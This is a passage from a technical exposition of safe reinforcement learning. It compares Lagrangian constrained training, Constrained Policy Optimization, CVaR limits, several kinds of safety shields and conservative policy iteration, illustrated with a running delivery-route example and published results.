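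Finding this penalty, λ, by trial and error takes the agent over the limit. Suppose α = 15, λ starts at 0, and each policy step finds the best policy for the current λ. At first the agent always uses route B, which causes 0.5 expected harm events a day. This is 0.4 over the limit, so λ rises by 6 a round. After four rounds, λ reaches 24 and the agent switches to route A. Expected harm is now 0, which is 0.1 below the limit, so λ falls by 1.5 a round. When λ reaches 19.5, the agent switches back to route B for a round and λ jumps to 25.5. From then on, the agent repeats a cycle of one round on route B and four on route A. Expected harm averages exactly 0.1 events a day over the cycle, but in any given round it is either 0.5 or 0.

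A neural network changes more gradually, so its cost tends to oscillate. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this with control theory. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling. It peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit, and the large penalty then pushes the cost further down than necessary. They also point out that the convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

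According to *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the guarantees for such methods typically concern the average violation. The cycle in the example meets a limit on average harm, even though one policy in five causes five times the permitted harm.

Starting with a higher multiplier helps early in training. In two simple tasks, Achiam, Held and colleagues (*Constrained Policy Optimization*, 2017) started it at 1,000 instead of 0. The agent then kept to the limit, but its return could be substantially lower. They also argue that a high start isn't enough in general, because the multiplier may have fallen by the time the agent discovers a new and dangerous behaviour.

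Stooke and colleagues' remedy adds two terms to the multiplier, one proportional to the current violation and one proportional to its rate of change. The multiplier then responds immediately to a violation and starts to fall when the cost does. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, go further by estimating the disturbances that learning causes and correcting for them. They also tighten the limit gradually, starting from the agent's initial cost.

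They tested this on simulated car-like robots trained with PPO, a widely used policy-learning algorithm. With the ordinary multiplier, the agent exceeded the limit for 68% of training in one task and 81% in another. The method of Stooke and colleagues reduced these shares to 62% and 72%, and the new method reduced them to 42% and 47%. Some of the remaining violations are deliberate, because the new method tightens the limit gradually and so permits violations at the start.

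*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network that gives each state its own multiplier, and reports smaller swings and fewer violations than an earlier method of this kind.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy during training close to the limit, not only the last one. CPO calculates the multiplier from scratch at each update. It also keeps each policy change small by restricting the new policy to a *trust region*, the set of policies whose average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current policy is at most δ.

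The reason for small steps is that the agent has data only from its current policy πₖ. To predict the cost of a new policy π, CPO assumes that π will visit the same states as πₖ and only choose different actions there. It looks for the policy in the trust region with the highest predicted return, subject to

J_C(πₖ) + E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

Here A(s, a) is the extra cost of taking action a in state s and then following πₖ, compared with following πₖ from the start. The average E is over the states that πₖ visits and the actions that π would choose in them. The prediction can be wrong because π may lead the agent to other states. Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost after an update is at most

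d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average extra cost, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions bring in any state. A smaller trust region gives a smaller possible violation.

The delivery example suits CPO because the next state is always the next delivery, whichever route the agent takes, so the predicted cost is exact if p is known. With p = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, consider an agent that starts by using route B for 5% of deliveries. Successive updates raise this share to about 8%, 13% and 17%, and then to 20%, where the constraint stops it. The expected harm rises from 0.025 to 0.1 a day and never exceeds the limit, whereas the Lagrangian run began at 0.5.

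The guarantee weakens quickly on harder problems. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term of the bound is about 1,400 · ε. If a step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once ε exceeds about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update guaranteed to satisfy the constraint exactly, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

The algorithm used in practice approximates further, with linear approximations of the return and the cost and a quadratic approximation of the divergence, all estimated from samples. In the example, a hundred days at the limit would produce ten harm events on average, with a standard deviation of about three, so the estimated cost would typically be off by almost a third.

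CPO has three precautions against these errors. It shortens a proposed step until the estimated constraint holds. If no policy in the trust region seems feasible, it ignores reward and takes a step chosen only to reduce cost. The designer can also add a safety margin to the cost. Achiam and colleagues used a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state as this margin.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested its method, CPO, on simulated robots that earned reward for running in a circle wider than the permitted area, or for collecting apples among bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method with equivalent policy updates often overshot or undershot it. On one task, a four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method roughly respected the limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350, when its cost rose sharply. A fixed penalty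 did even worse on that task. With a penalty of 1, the robot incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

Later comparisons have been less favorable to CPO. Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better in Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks with hazards. *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark, also finds Lagrangian methods the safest overall, while CPO and its relatives earn more reward but are less safe, especially with complex robots. Both approaches have nevertheless become the usual baselines, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents them side by side.

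### What zero violation means

A guarantee of zero violations has different meanings in recent papers. In some, it means no harm at all, which corresponds to a limit of d = 0. In others, the limit is positive, and the guarantee means that every policy used during training stays within it.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue for a cost limit of 0 where any violation, such as a robot colliding with a person, would be catastrophic. This limit is difficult for older algorithms that use a Lagrange multiplier. The cost can't be below 0, so the multiplier can only rise, and it can't come back down if it gets too high.

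CPO can get stuck in a different way. Wagner and colleagues describe an agent that must enter a certain state to earn its reward, where it can act safely or unsafely. The best policy is to enter and act safely. But while the agent still sometimes acts unsafely, it can reduce its cost by entering less often, and CPO never makes it enter more often than it did at the start.

The paper's own algorithm requires only a fixed fraction (75% in the main tests) of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. The results below are from a task in which a simulated robot must reach goals among hazards, with the cost limit set to 0 for the older methods.

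| Method | Episodes without any violation | Average reward, counting episodes with a violation as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian with PPO | 47% | 1.3 |
| Lagrangian with TRPO, a trust-region algorithm | 79% | 0.09 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 |

SB-TRPO has the best reward, but almost a third of its episodes contain a violation. CPO is safer but fails at the task. No method that Wagner and colleagues tested came near perfect safety on the harder tasks, and they recommend combining their method with safeguards at run time. They consider only the final policy and assume that training happens in a simulator or another controlled setting.

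*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives a stronger guarantee for an agent that learns in the real world. If the designer knows a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, the paper's algorithm keeps every episode within the limit with arbitrarily high probability. The reward it loses over K episodes, compared with the best feasible policy, grows roughly as √K. The algorithm considers only policies that would stay within the limit even under the highest costs consistent with the data, and it chooses among them using optimistic estimates of reward.

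In the delivery example, always taking route A is such a policy. An agent with no information about p can still use route B once every ten days on average, because even p = 1 would then cause only 0.1 expected harm events a day. The log of twenty harmless uses gives an upper 95% confidence limit of 0.139 for p, which allows 0.72 uses a day. After 39 more harmless uses, the limit drops to 0.05 and the agent may use route B twice a day. (An agent that repeats this calculation needs a somewhat stricter confidence limit for the bound to hold at every step.) The guardrail rejected route B for ever, but this agent can start using it because the budget allows a few trials. However, "zero violation" still permits one harm event every ten days on average.

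If such a policy exists but the designer doesn't know it, Liu and colleagues can guarantee only that the total violation stays bounded. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar guarantee. The agent's policies may be unsafe during an initial estimation phase, but with high probability all later ones are safe. The total violation then doesn't depend on how long the agent runs afterwards, though a serious accident could still happen during the initial phase.

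### Limits on the worst days

To limit harm on the worst days, designers usually constrain the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) instead of the average cost. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) defines CVaR as the expected cost over the worst fraction ε of outcomes. If the cost is the number of harm events in a day and ε = 5%, CVaR is the average number of harm events on the worst 5% of days.

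The table compares three cases that all meet the limit of 0.1 on average. In the third, the fault described earlier occurs on one day in twenty and makes every use of route B harmful.

| Case | Expected harm events per day | Probability of at least one | Average on the worst 5% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two uses every day, p = 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.098 | 1.05 |
| Ten uses on one day in five, p = 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.080 | 1.39 |
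| Two uses every day, with the fault | 0.1 | 0.050 | 2 |

From top to bottom, harm occurs on fewer days but the worst days get worse. A limit on the daily probability of harm would favour the fault, while a limit on CVaR would favour two independent uses every day.

To train with such a limit, an algorithm can use the fact that the CVaR of a cost X is the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

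t + E[max(X − t, 0)] / ε

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) adds t to the quantities that the Lagrangian method learns. It updates the policy while holding λ and t fixed, then adjusts λ and t using the same trial runs. *TRC* (2023) adds a CVaR limit to a trust-region method like CPO.

*Saute RL* (2022) reports large differences in safety cost between methods that limit it in different ways. On a simulated driving task, the average cost during training was about 17 for CPO, and one episode in a hundred had a cost of 73 or more. With a Lagrangian method that limited CVaR, the average was 1, and one episode in a hundred had a cost of 39 or more. The paper's own method, which aims to satisfy the limit in practically every episode, had an average of 0.2 and no cost in at least 99% of episodes. A CVaR limit is stricter than a limit on the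 average, so a lower average cost is expected, but the agent gave up little to achieve it, since all three methods had similar scores on the task itself.

For rare yes-or-no harm, a CVaR limit has the same effect as choosing a smaller d. If harm occurs on fewer than 5% of days, all of it falls within the worst 5%, so CVaR is twenty times the average. In the delivery example, a CVaR limit of 0.1 is therefore a limit of 0.005 on the average. For p = 0.05, this allows one use of route B every ten days and a return of 10.1 instead of 12. CVaR is more useful when some accidents or days are much worse than others.

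Tail risk is hard to estimate because a hundred days of experience include only five from the worst 5%. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates from moderately bad outcomes to very bad ones. This could work for financial losses, but not for a log of twenty entries that all read "no harm", because it contains no moderately bad outcomes to extrapolate from.

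### Learning the cost by causing it

Limits on the average and limits on the tail both require the agent to know the cost. Suppose it trains on the log of twenty harmless uses of route B and estimates p as the observed rate, 0 out of 20. The estimated cost of every policy is then 0, the multiplier falls to 0 and stays there, and the constraint never binds. The agent uses route B for every delivery. If p is really 0.05, it causes an expected 0.5 harm events a day, five times the limit, although training showed no violations.

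The fault lies in the estimate, and a designer can put a more cautious one into the same linear program:

| Value of p used in training | Uses of route B per day | Return | Expected harm events per day if p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the rate in the log | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 0.017, the average over the posterior | 5.8 | 15.8 | 0.29 |
| 0.05, the plausible-set bound for δ = 0.1 | 2 | 12 | 0.1 |

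The method in the last row combines the guardrail's harm bound with a constraint on the day's total. It stays within the limit under both theories that remain plausible given the log, and still earns 2 more than rejecting route B outright. But standard constrained algorithms estimate the expected cost without allowing for uncertainty in that estimate, unless the designer adds such an allowance.

If the agent keeps learning while it works, it will correct the estimate, but it will cause some harm in the process. If p = 0.05 and the agent takes route B for every delivery, the first harm event comes after two days on average. For rare events, the relative error of an estimated rate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of events seen, so an estimate with a typical error of 20% requires about 25 harm events. This number hardly depends on p, but the events take longer to accumulate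 when p is smaller.

Information from outside the log can replace some of this experience. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies logs with no unsafe examples and gives the learner a plain-language description of the safety constraint. That may help if the description identifies which states are dangerous. In the delivery example, the designer already knows what counts as harm and is missing only how often it occurs, which a description of the constraint wouldn't provide.

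### Large problems without a model

The main argument for constrained reinforcement learning is that it works where the alternatives are hard to compute. It needs only a cost signal and a way to try out policies, not a list of theories, a posterior or transition probabilities. Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can be used for the policy step, and the finished policy needs no check on each action. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with a state of 102 numbers, using a neural network with several thousand parameters. Summing over all states or all possible histories would be infeasible for a problem of that size. Wagner and colleagues likewise note that shields typically require accurate models and can take a lot of computation to run.

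This argument is strong for robots in simulation but weaker for an agent that has to learn on the job, because these algorithms need a great deal of experience. Wagner and colleagues trained each policy for 20 million steps, which would take about 5,500 years at ten deliveries a day. In practice, then, even an algorithm that doesn't require a model often has to be trained in a simulator, which is itself a model. For a robot that must not bump into obstacles, engineers can build a good simulator from known physics and geometry. A simulator of the delivery routes would need a value for p, and the agent would learn to act on whatever value the designer had put in.

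## Shields computed from a known model

Suppose the designer now knows that p is exactly 0.05. An agent trained with the Lagrangian method would still exceed its limit at times during training. With a complete model, the designer can instead calculate in advance which actions are too dangerous and install a shield that blocks them.

### Accepting no risk

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, which later papers call the classical shield, accepts no risk at all. The calculation works backwards from harm:

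1. Start with the set of all states in which no harm has occurred.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead out of the set, however small the probability.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

The agent can avoid harm for certain from any state that remains. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are among these states.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. Step 2 first removes the states in which the car will go over the edge on the next move whatever the driver does. It then removes the states from which the car can only reach those removed states, and so on. The shield therefore makes the car brake well before the edge, when an observer would still see nothing wrong.

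The shield calculation treats the agent and its environment as players in a game, in which the environment may pick any possible outcome. It therefore requires knowing which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. It can also cover rules about sequences of events. For example, to enforce a rule that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens, the state must include how long the valve has been open. The amount of computation depends on the rule and the parts of the environment that affect it, so the designer can leave everything else out of the model.

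The designer can put the shield before the agent's decision, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the decision, where it replaces the chosen action only if that action is unsafe.

This shield is safe because every state in the set has at least one action that keeps the agent in the set. It is also maximally permissive, meaning that it never interferes with a risk-free policy. Each blocked action has some chance of leading to a state where the agent can no longer be certain of avoiding harm, so any policy that takes one carries some risk, and the acceptable risk is zero.

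In the delivery example, the shield blocks route B every time and the agent earns 10 a day. The shield would still block route B if p were one in a million.

### Comparing an action with the safest one

In many environments no policy is free of risk, and in others only a useless one is. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore proposed a shield that tolerates some risk. For each state s, they calculate the lowest probability of eventual harm that any policy can achieve from there, V(s). The risk of an action a is then

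R(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

This is the probability of harm if the agent takes action a now and makes the safest choices from then on. The designer picks a factor κ between 0 and 1 (Jansen and colleagues write δ), and the shield allows the action if

κ · R(s, a) ≤ V(s)

The shield allows only the safest actions when κ = 1, actions up to twice as risky as the safest one when κ = 0.5, and all actions when κ = 0.

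The test is relative because in some states every action may be dangerous. An absolute threshold could then leave the agent with no allowed action, but the relative test always allows the safest one. Jansen and colleagues prove that their shield always leaves the agent at least one action and never raises the lowest risk the agent can achieve. The designer can also change κ while the agent is running.

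Their method has an advantage in large environments because it ignores anything that affects only reward. In Pac-Man, the shield needs the positions of the player and the ghosts but not which pellets the player has eaten. Each pellet tracked would double the number of states. In their experiments, the safety models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full models.

The model still has to predict how the other characters move. Jansen and colleagues observe these characters in small arenas, count how often they make each move given the player's approximate position, and treat the resulting frequencies as the true probabilities. All the results in this section assume the model's probabilities are correct, so errors in such estimates would carry over to the shield.

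The relative test doesn't help in the delivery example. Route A carries no risk, so V(s) is 0 and route B passes only if κ · 0.05 ≤ 0. Any κ above 0 therefore gives the same result as the classical shield. A shield could instead allow any action whose risk is at most a fixed margin above that of the safest one. With a margin of 0.06, route B passes at every delivery, because each time its risk is 0.05 if the agent uses route A afterwards. The agent therefore uses route B all day, with a 40% chance of harm.

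The relative test can fail in the same way when some risk is unavoidable. Heck and colleagues give an example with three states in a row. In the third state, the agent faces a 0.1 probability of harm whatever it does. In each of the first two, it can either move on safely or take an action with a 0.1 probability of immediate harm.

The lowest possible risk is 0.1. Taking the dangerous action once raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so with κ = 0.5 the shield allows the dangerous action in both states. An agent that takes it both times has a 0.271 probability of harm. If the limit for the whole run is 0.2, the agent may take the dangerous action in either state but not in both. Whether it may take the action in the second state therefore depends on what it did in the first, but this shield's decisions depend only on the current state.

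### Why a shield can't always be both safe and permissive

Heck and colleagues prove that giving the shield a memory is not enough to restore both guarantees of the classical shield. In their terms, a shield is *safe* if it keeps the probability of harm over a whole run within the limit, whatever policy proposes the actions. It is *permissive* if it never changes a choice of any policy that is already within the limit. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield is both safe and permissive.

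Their environment has five states. From the start state, the agent moves left or right with equal probability. On either side, it can choose an action that always leads to harm or one that always leads to a safe end state. Suppose the limit is 0.5, and consider three policies.

| Policy | Choice on the left | Choice on the right | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful on the left only | harm | safe end | 0.5 |
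| Harmful on the right only | safe end | harm | 0.5 |
| Harmful on both sides | harm | harm | 1 |

Suppose the coin sends the agent left and the agent chooses the harmful action. A permissive shield has to allow this, because the agent's policy may be harmful only on the left, which is within the limit. By the same argument, it has to allow the harmful action on the right. But then it also allows a policy that is harmful on both sides and certain to cause harm, so no shield in this example can be both permissive and safe.

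More memory doesn't help, because the shield would need to know what the policy would have done in other runs. On the left, two of the policies have behaved identically and differ only in what they would have done on the right. As Heck and colleagues explain, the probability of harm depends on a policy's choices in every possible run, and a shield has access to only one. This problem doesn't arise when the limit is 0, because a single risky choice shows that a policy breaks the limit.

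The conflict can also arise in ordinary work, not just in an artificial choice between certain harm and complete safety. Suppose that half of all days are wet, that a fast delivery plan carries a 20% chance of harm on any day, and that the limit is a 10% chance of harm per day, assessed before the weather is known. The limit allows an agent to use the fast plan on wet days only or on dry days only. But when the agent chooses the fast plan on a wet day, a shield can't determine what the agent would have chosen on a dry day.

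The conflict in the theorem doesn't arise in every environment. If the delivery agent doesn't choose at random, its choices still affect the probability of harm during the day in only one course of events, the one in which no harm has occurred so far. A shield with memory can then be both safe and permissive.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield can't observe what a policy would have done elsewhere, so its design requires an assumption about that behavior. Heck and colleagues study two extreme assumptions.

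The *optimistic shield* calculates as if the policy made the safest choices in every other course of events. It keeps a running total of the extra risk that the agent has taken:

extra risk = Σ Pr(run up to step k) · [R(sₖ, aₖ) − V(sₖ)]

The sum covers all steps so far, including the action the agent now proposes, with each step weighted by the probability of reaching it. The shield allows the action if the sum is no more than the limit minus the lowest achievable risk.

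In the delivery example with a daily limit of 0.1, the first use of route B adds 0.05. The second adds 0.95 × 0.05, which brings the total to 0.0975. A third would bring it to 0.143, so the shield blocks it. An agent that always proposes route B therefore uses it for the first two deliveries and route A for the other eight.

The total can never exceed the policy's true extra risk over all possible runs, so a policy within the limit never triggers the shield. The optimistic shield is therefore permissive, but it isn't safe in general. In the coin example it allows harm on both sides, because on each side it calculates as if the agent would have behaved safely on the other. Heck and colleagues prove the weaker guarantee that the choices the shield has allowed in a run are always consistent with some policy within the limit.

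The *pessimistic shield* instead assumes that the policy would make the most dangerous choices everywhere else. It adds up how much the agent's actual choices have reduced the risk from the highest that any policy could cause. It allows a risky action only when this total reduction is at least the highest possible risk minus the limit. The whole policy is then at least that much safer than the worst one, so its risk is within the limit.

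In the delivery example, the worst policy always uses route B and has a 0.401 probability of harm. The shield therefore blocks route B until the total reaches 0.301. It reaches this after eight uses of route A, when using route B for both remaining deliveries would bring the day's risk only to 0.0975. The agent can then use route B for those two deliveries. It earns as much here as under the optimistic shield, but it would earn less than under that shield if the best-paid deliveries came in the morning. In the coin example, the pessimistic shield blocks the harmful action on both sides, so the risk is 0 although the limit is 0.5.

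A *saturated shield* is a safe shield that can't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the coin example, one saturated shield allows the harmful action on the left and blocks it on the right, and another does the reverse. Others divide the risk, for instance by allowing harm with a probability of up to 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists. There are usually many, and none of these three is more permissive than the others, so somebody has to decide which acceptable policies the shield will rule out.

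Heck and colleagues' *offline* shield uses the agent's own past behaviour to decide which actions to allow. It starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the agent's past choices, each with the history that led to it. It adds a choice to the allowed set if even the most dangerous policy the larger set permits would stay within the limit. The order of the log matters, because useless risks near the beginning can use up the permitted risk that more useful ones would have needed.

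The *online* shield does the same while the agent is working, so it needs no log at the start. It blocks a new risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next run on. It can't add choices in the middle of a run. If it did, it could allow the harmful action on the left once the agent was sent left, and on the right once the agent was sent right. Each decision would look safe on its own, but together they would make harm certain.

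A *memoryless* variant decides only from the current state. It can learn from less data and usually takes less storage, but it can't distinguish an agent that has used up its allowed risk from one that has taken none.

### What the shields allowed in practice

Heck and colleagues tested these shields in four simulated environments: a slippery corridor with a pit, a device that must serve requests before its battery runs out, and two versions of a drone delivery task. In each environment they used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random. They set three limits between 0.01 and 0.2 for each environment.

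The table shows results for the greedy agent with a limit of 0.2. Each shield cell gives the probability of harm, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged. The "fixed margin" column gives results for the additive test that allowed every use of route B.

| Environment (states) | No shield | Classical | Fixed margin | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
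| Corridor (15) | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0.125, 74% | 0.125, 94% | 0.125, 97% | 0.125, 74% |
| Battery (797) | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.062, 87% | 0.097, 91% | 0.155, 92% |
| Small drone task (1,859) | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% | 0.054, 24% |
| Large drone task (87,000) | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% | 0, 16% |

The classical shield is very strict where small risks are everywhere. In the corridor, the greedy agent stayed within the limit without any shield, but the classical shield still changed 98% of its choices, compared with only 3% for the offline shield.

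The fixed margin has unpredictable effects. In the large drone task, it kept the risk within the limit and allowed more than any shield with a guarantee. In the battery task, it blocked almost nothing, and the probability of harm stayed at 0.479 even when the limit was 0.01. The agent could avoid harm entirely in all four environments, so the relative test of Jansen and colleagues gave the same results as the classical shield.

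The optimistic and pessimistic shields did poorly. The pessimistic shield allowed almost the same choices as the classical shield. The optimistic shield far exceeded the limit in some cases. With this shield and a limit of 0.2, the random agent in the corridor had a 0.729 probability of harm, almost the same as without a shield.

Not all these figures are directly comparable. Heck and colleagues calculated most of the harm probabilities exactly, but had to simulate runs of 50 steps for the optimistic and online shields. In the battery task, the optimistic shield blocked practically none of the greedy agent's choices, yet the simulated probability of harm was only 0.165, compared with 0.479 without a shield, probably because much of the harm comes after step 50. The short runs may also partly explain the online shield's low figure in the same task, though its guarantee is proved and doesn't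 depend on the simulation.

The test conditions also might have been easier for the offline shields than conditions elsewhere, since each shield was built from a million steps of the agent it then shielded. An agent that keeps changing its behaviour as it learns will produce histories that aren't in the log. The results for random agents suggest that this matters. In the small drone task, the offline shield allowed the random agent no more than the classical shield did (72% of choices), probably because a random agent rarely repeats a long history. The memoryless shield, which doesn't need exact repeats, allowed 81% with a limit of 0.2.

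Speed wasn't a problem in these environments. On a single processor core, every shield handled at least about 700 queries a second, including the time to simulate the environment. In the large drone task, the classical shield handled about 2,200, the offline shield 1,800 and the online shield 900. The online shield slows down with longer runs because it has longer histories to process. In the small drone task, its speed fell from 2,200 queries a second with 10-step runs to 300 with 200-step runs, which is still under 4 milliseconds per query. No shield added more than 500 megabytes of memory.

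In most cases, the offline shield reached nearly its full permissiveness after about 40,000 steps. That would take eleven years at ten deliveries a day, but a designer with a complete model can simulate the steps instead.

### Letting the agent declare its risk

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, claim that their shield keeps the probability of harm within a limit during and after training, and that the best policy under the shield is also the best of all policies that respect the limit. These claims seem to contradict the theorem.

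The shield adds a number q to each state, the highest probability of harm that the agent may still cause from there. At the start, q is the limit for the whole run. At every step, the agent chooses an action (or probabilities over actions) and also declares a new value q(s′) for each state it might reach next. The shield imposes two conditions:

- The average of the declared values, weighted by the probability of reaching each state, must not exceed the current q.
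- No declared value may be below the lowest risk achievable from that state.

The second condition stops the agent from committing to a level of safety it can't achieve. The shield calculates these lowest risks in advance from the model. Value iteration, the usual method, approaches them from below, so stopping early would underestimate the risks. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a variant that gives an upper bound and a limit on how far that bound can be from the true value.

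The proof of safety is by induction on the number of steps. Suppose the probability of harm within n steps is never more than the current q. The probability of harm within n + 1 steps is the average, over the possible next states, of the probability of harm within the remaining n steps. Each of these probabilities is at most the value declared for that next state, and the average of the declared values is at most q, so the claim also holds for n + 1 steps.

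To show that the shield doesn't exclude the best policy, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues translate any policy within the limit into the new form. At each step, the translated policy declares the original policy's true risk from each next state. These values average to the original policy's current risk, so they meet both conditions. The agent loses no return if the lowest risks are exact. With upper bounds instead, it may lose some, but the loss goes to zero as the bounds improve, provided at least one policy's risk is strictly below the limit.

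The coin example shows how this fits with the theorem. The agent starts with q = 0.5. If it intends to cause harm only on the left, it declares 1 for the left and 0 for the right, and the average is 0.5. If it intends to cause harm only on the right, it declares 0 for the left and 1 for the right. To cause harm on both sides, it would have to declare 1 for both, which the shield doesn't allow. The shield therefore permits both acceptable policies and excludes the unacceptable one.

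The theorem of Heck and colleagues applies to shields that decide only from the history and the current choice. Here the agent also states, before the coin lands, how much risk it will take on each side. Those shields lack this information, so the two results seem compatible. The agent can't gain by declaring falsely, because the declaration binds it. If it declares a risk of 0 for the right side and the coin sends it there, the shield allows only the safe end.

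This shield works only with an agent that declares how it will divide its risk, whereas the shields of Heck and colleagues can be added to an existing agent without changing it. The agent therefore has more to learn, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues warn that the larger state and action spaces may slow training. In every test, their agents stayed within the limit throughout training. The largest test was a version of Pac-Man whose safety model alone had over 100,000 states.

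### A day of deliveries with p known

In the delivery example, the agent starts the day with q = 0.1. If it uses route B, it must declare 1 for the outcome with harm, because the day then already counts as harmful. For the outcome without harm, it can declare at most (0.1 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 0.053. A second use without harm reduces this to 0.0028, which is too little for a certain third use. The agent could still choose at random to use route B a third time, with a probability of 5.5%, but the table leaves this out because it compares all the shields for an agent that follows a fixed plan and uses route B as often as it can.

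| Shield | Uses of route B | Return | Probability of harm in the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | none | 10 | 0 |
| Relative test, any κ above 0 | none | 10 | 0 |
| Limit of 0.06 on each action | all ten | 20 | 0.401 |
| Optimistic, limit of 0.1 on the day | the first two | 12 | 0.0975 |
| Pessimistic, limit of 0.1 on the day | the last two | 12 | 0.0975 |
| Declared risk, limit of 0.1 on the day | any two | 12 | 0.0975 |

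The shields give a return of 12, the same as constrained training with a limit of 0.1 expected harm events a day. The two limits are almost equivalent for such a small number of uses. The shields achieve this return without exceeding the limit on any day.

The figure of 12 assumes that the agent keeps to two uses of route B even if one of them causes harm, but the daily limit doesn't require this. After the first harm event, the probability of at least one is already 1, so the optimistic shield no longer blocks route B that day. An agent that always proposes route B would then earn 12.78 on average and cause 0.139 expected harm events a day instead of 0.1. If further harm matters, the designer has to add a rule that sends the agent back to route A after an accident, or count harm events in the state and limit their number.

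## Conservative policy improvement

A shield needs a model of the environment, but the designer may have only logged data and a policy that has worked so far. Conservative policy improvement uses these to produce a new policy, with a guarantee that its return will be at most slightly lower than the existing policy's. Because the guarantee applies to return, it limits harm only to the extent that the reward accounts for harm.

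Suppose each harm event in the delivery example is worth −50. A use of route B is then worth 2 − 50p on average, which is 1.5, −0.5 or −13 under the three theories. Route A is worth 1, so route B is better only if p is below 0.02. The baseline takes route A for 99% of deliveries and route B for the other 1%, so the log's twenty uses of route B represent about 2,000 deliveries, or 200 days of work.

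### Small steps away from the old policy

Policy iteration, a standard way to improve a policy, estimates the value of every action under the current policy and then switches to the best-looking action in every state. Errors in the estimates can make the new policy much worse than the old one. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed *conservative policy iteration*, which mixes the new policy π′ into the old policy π:

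π_new = (1 − α) · π + α · π′

With α = 0.05, the agent follows π′ for one decision in twenty and π for the rest. Let 𝔸 be the average advantage of π′, meaning how much better its actions are than those of π in the states that π visits. Let ε be the largest average advantage, in absolute value, that π′ has in any single state. With returns multiplied by 1 − γ, which puts them on the scale of a single reward, the improvement is at least

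α / (1 − γ) · [𝔸 − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α))]

The proof splits time at the agent's first action from π′. Before that point, the agent visits the same states as under π, so 𝔸 correctly describes the gain. Afterwards, it may be in states where π′ is bad, and the penalty term covers the worst case. The gain is proportional to α and the penalty roughly to α², so a small enough step always helps if 𝔸 is positive.

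The steps that guarantee improvement are very small. If rewards lie between 0 and R, Kakade and Langford choose α = (1 − γ)𝔸 / 4R, which guarantees an improvement of at least 𝔸² / 8R. For γ = 0.9, R = 1 and 𝔸 = 0.1, the agent changes at most one decision in 400 and gains at least 0.00125.

Each update also needs a new estimate of 𝔸. With two actions, an accuracy of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the proof requires hundreds of thousands of trial runs before each of up to 7,200 updates. The agent must be able to restart these runs from states spread widely over the environment, which usually requires a simulator. The guarantee covers the average return from those restart states, and Kakade and Langford acknowledge that an update can't always improve both this average and the return from the agent's real starting point.

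In the delivery example, switching entirely to route B would mean a loss of 14.85 a day if p = 0.05, while a step of α = 0.05 in that direction would mean a loss of only 0.74. But an agent that relied on the same log, which records no harm, for every step would keep moving towards route B, so the fresh trials are as important as the small steps.

Constrained Policy Optimization limits its updates for a similar reason, and *Safe Policy Iteration* lists several other algorithms that take small steps. The guarantee is harder to keep when a neural network replaces the table of values. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that no version of conservative policy iteration, or of its extension, safe policy iteration, keeps the guarantee at each step with such approximations. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, approach the problem by learning a model of the environment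 and keeping each new policy close to the current one. They prove steady improvement under their conditions, and on 57 Atari games their algorithm matched or exceeded PPO.

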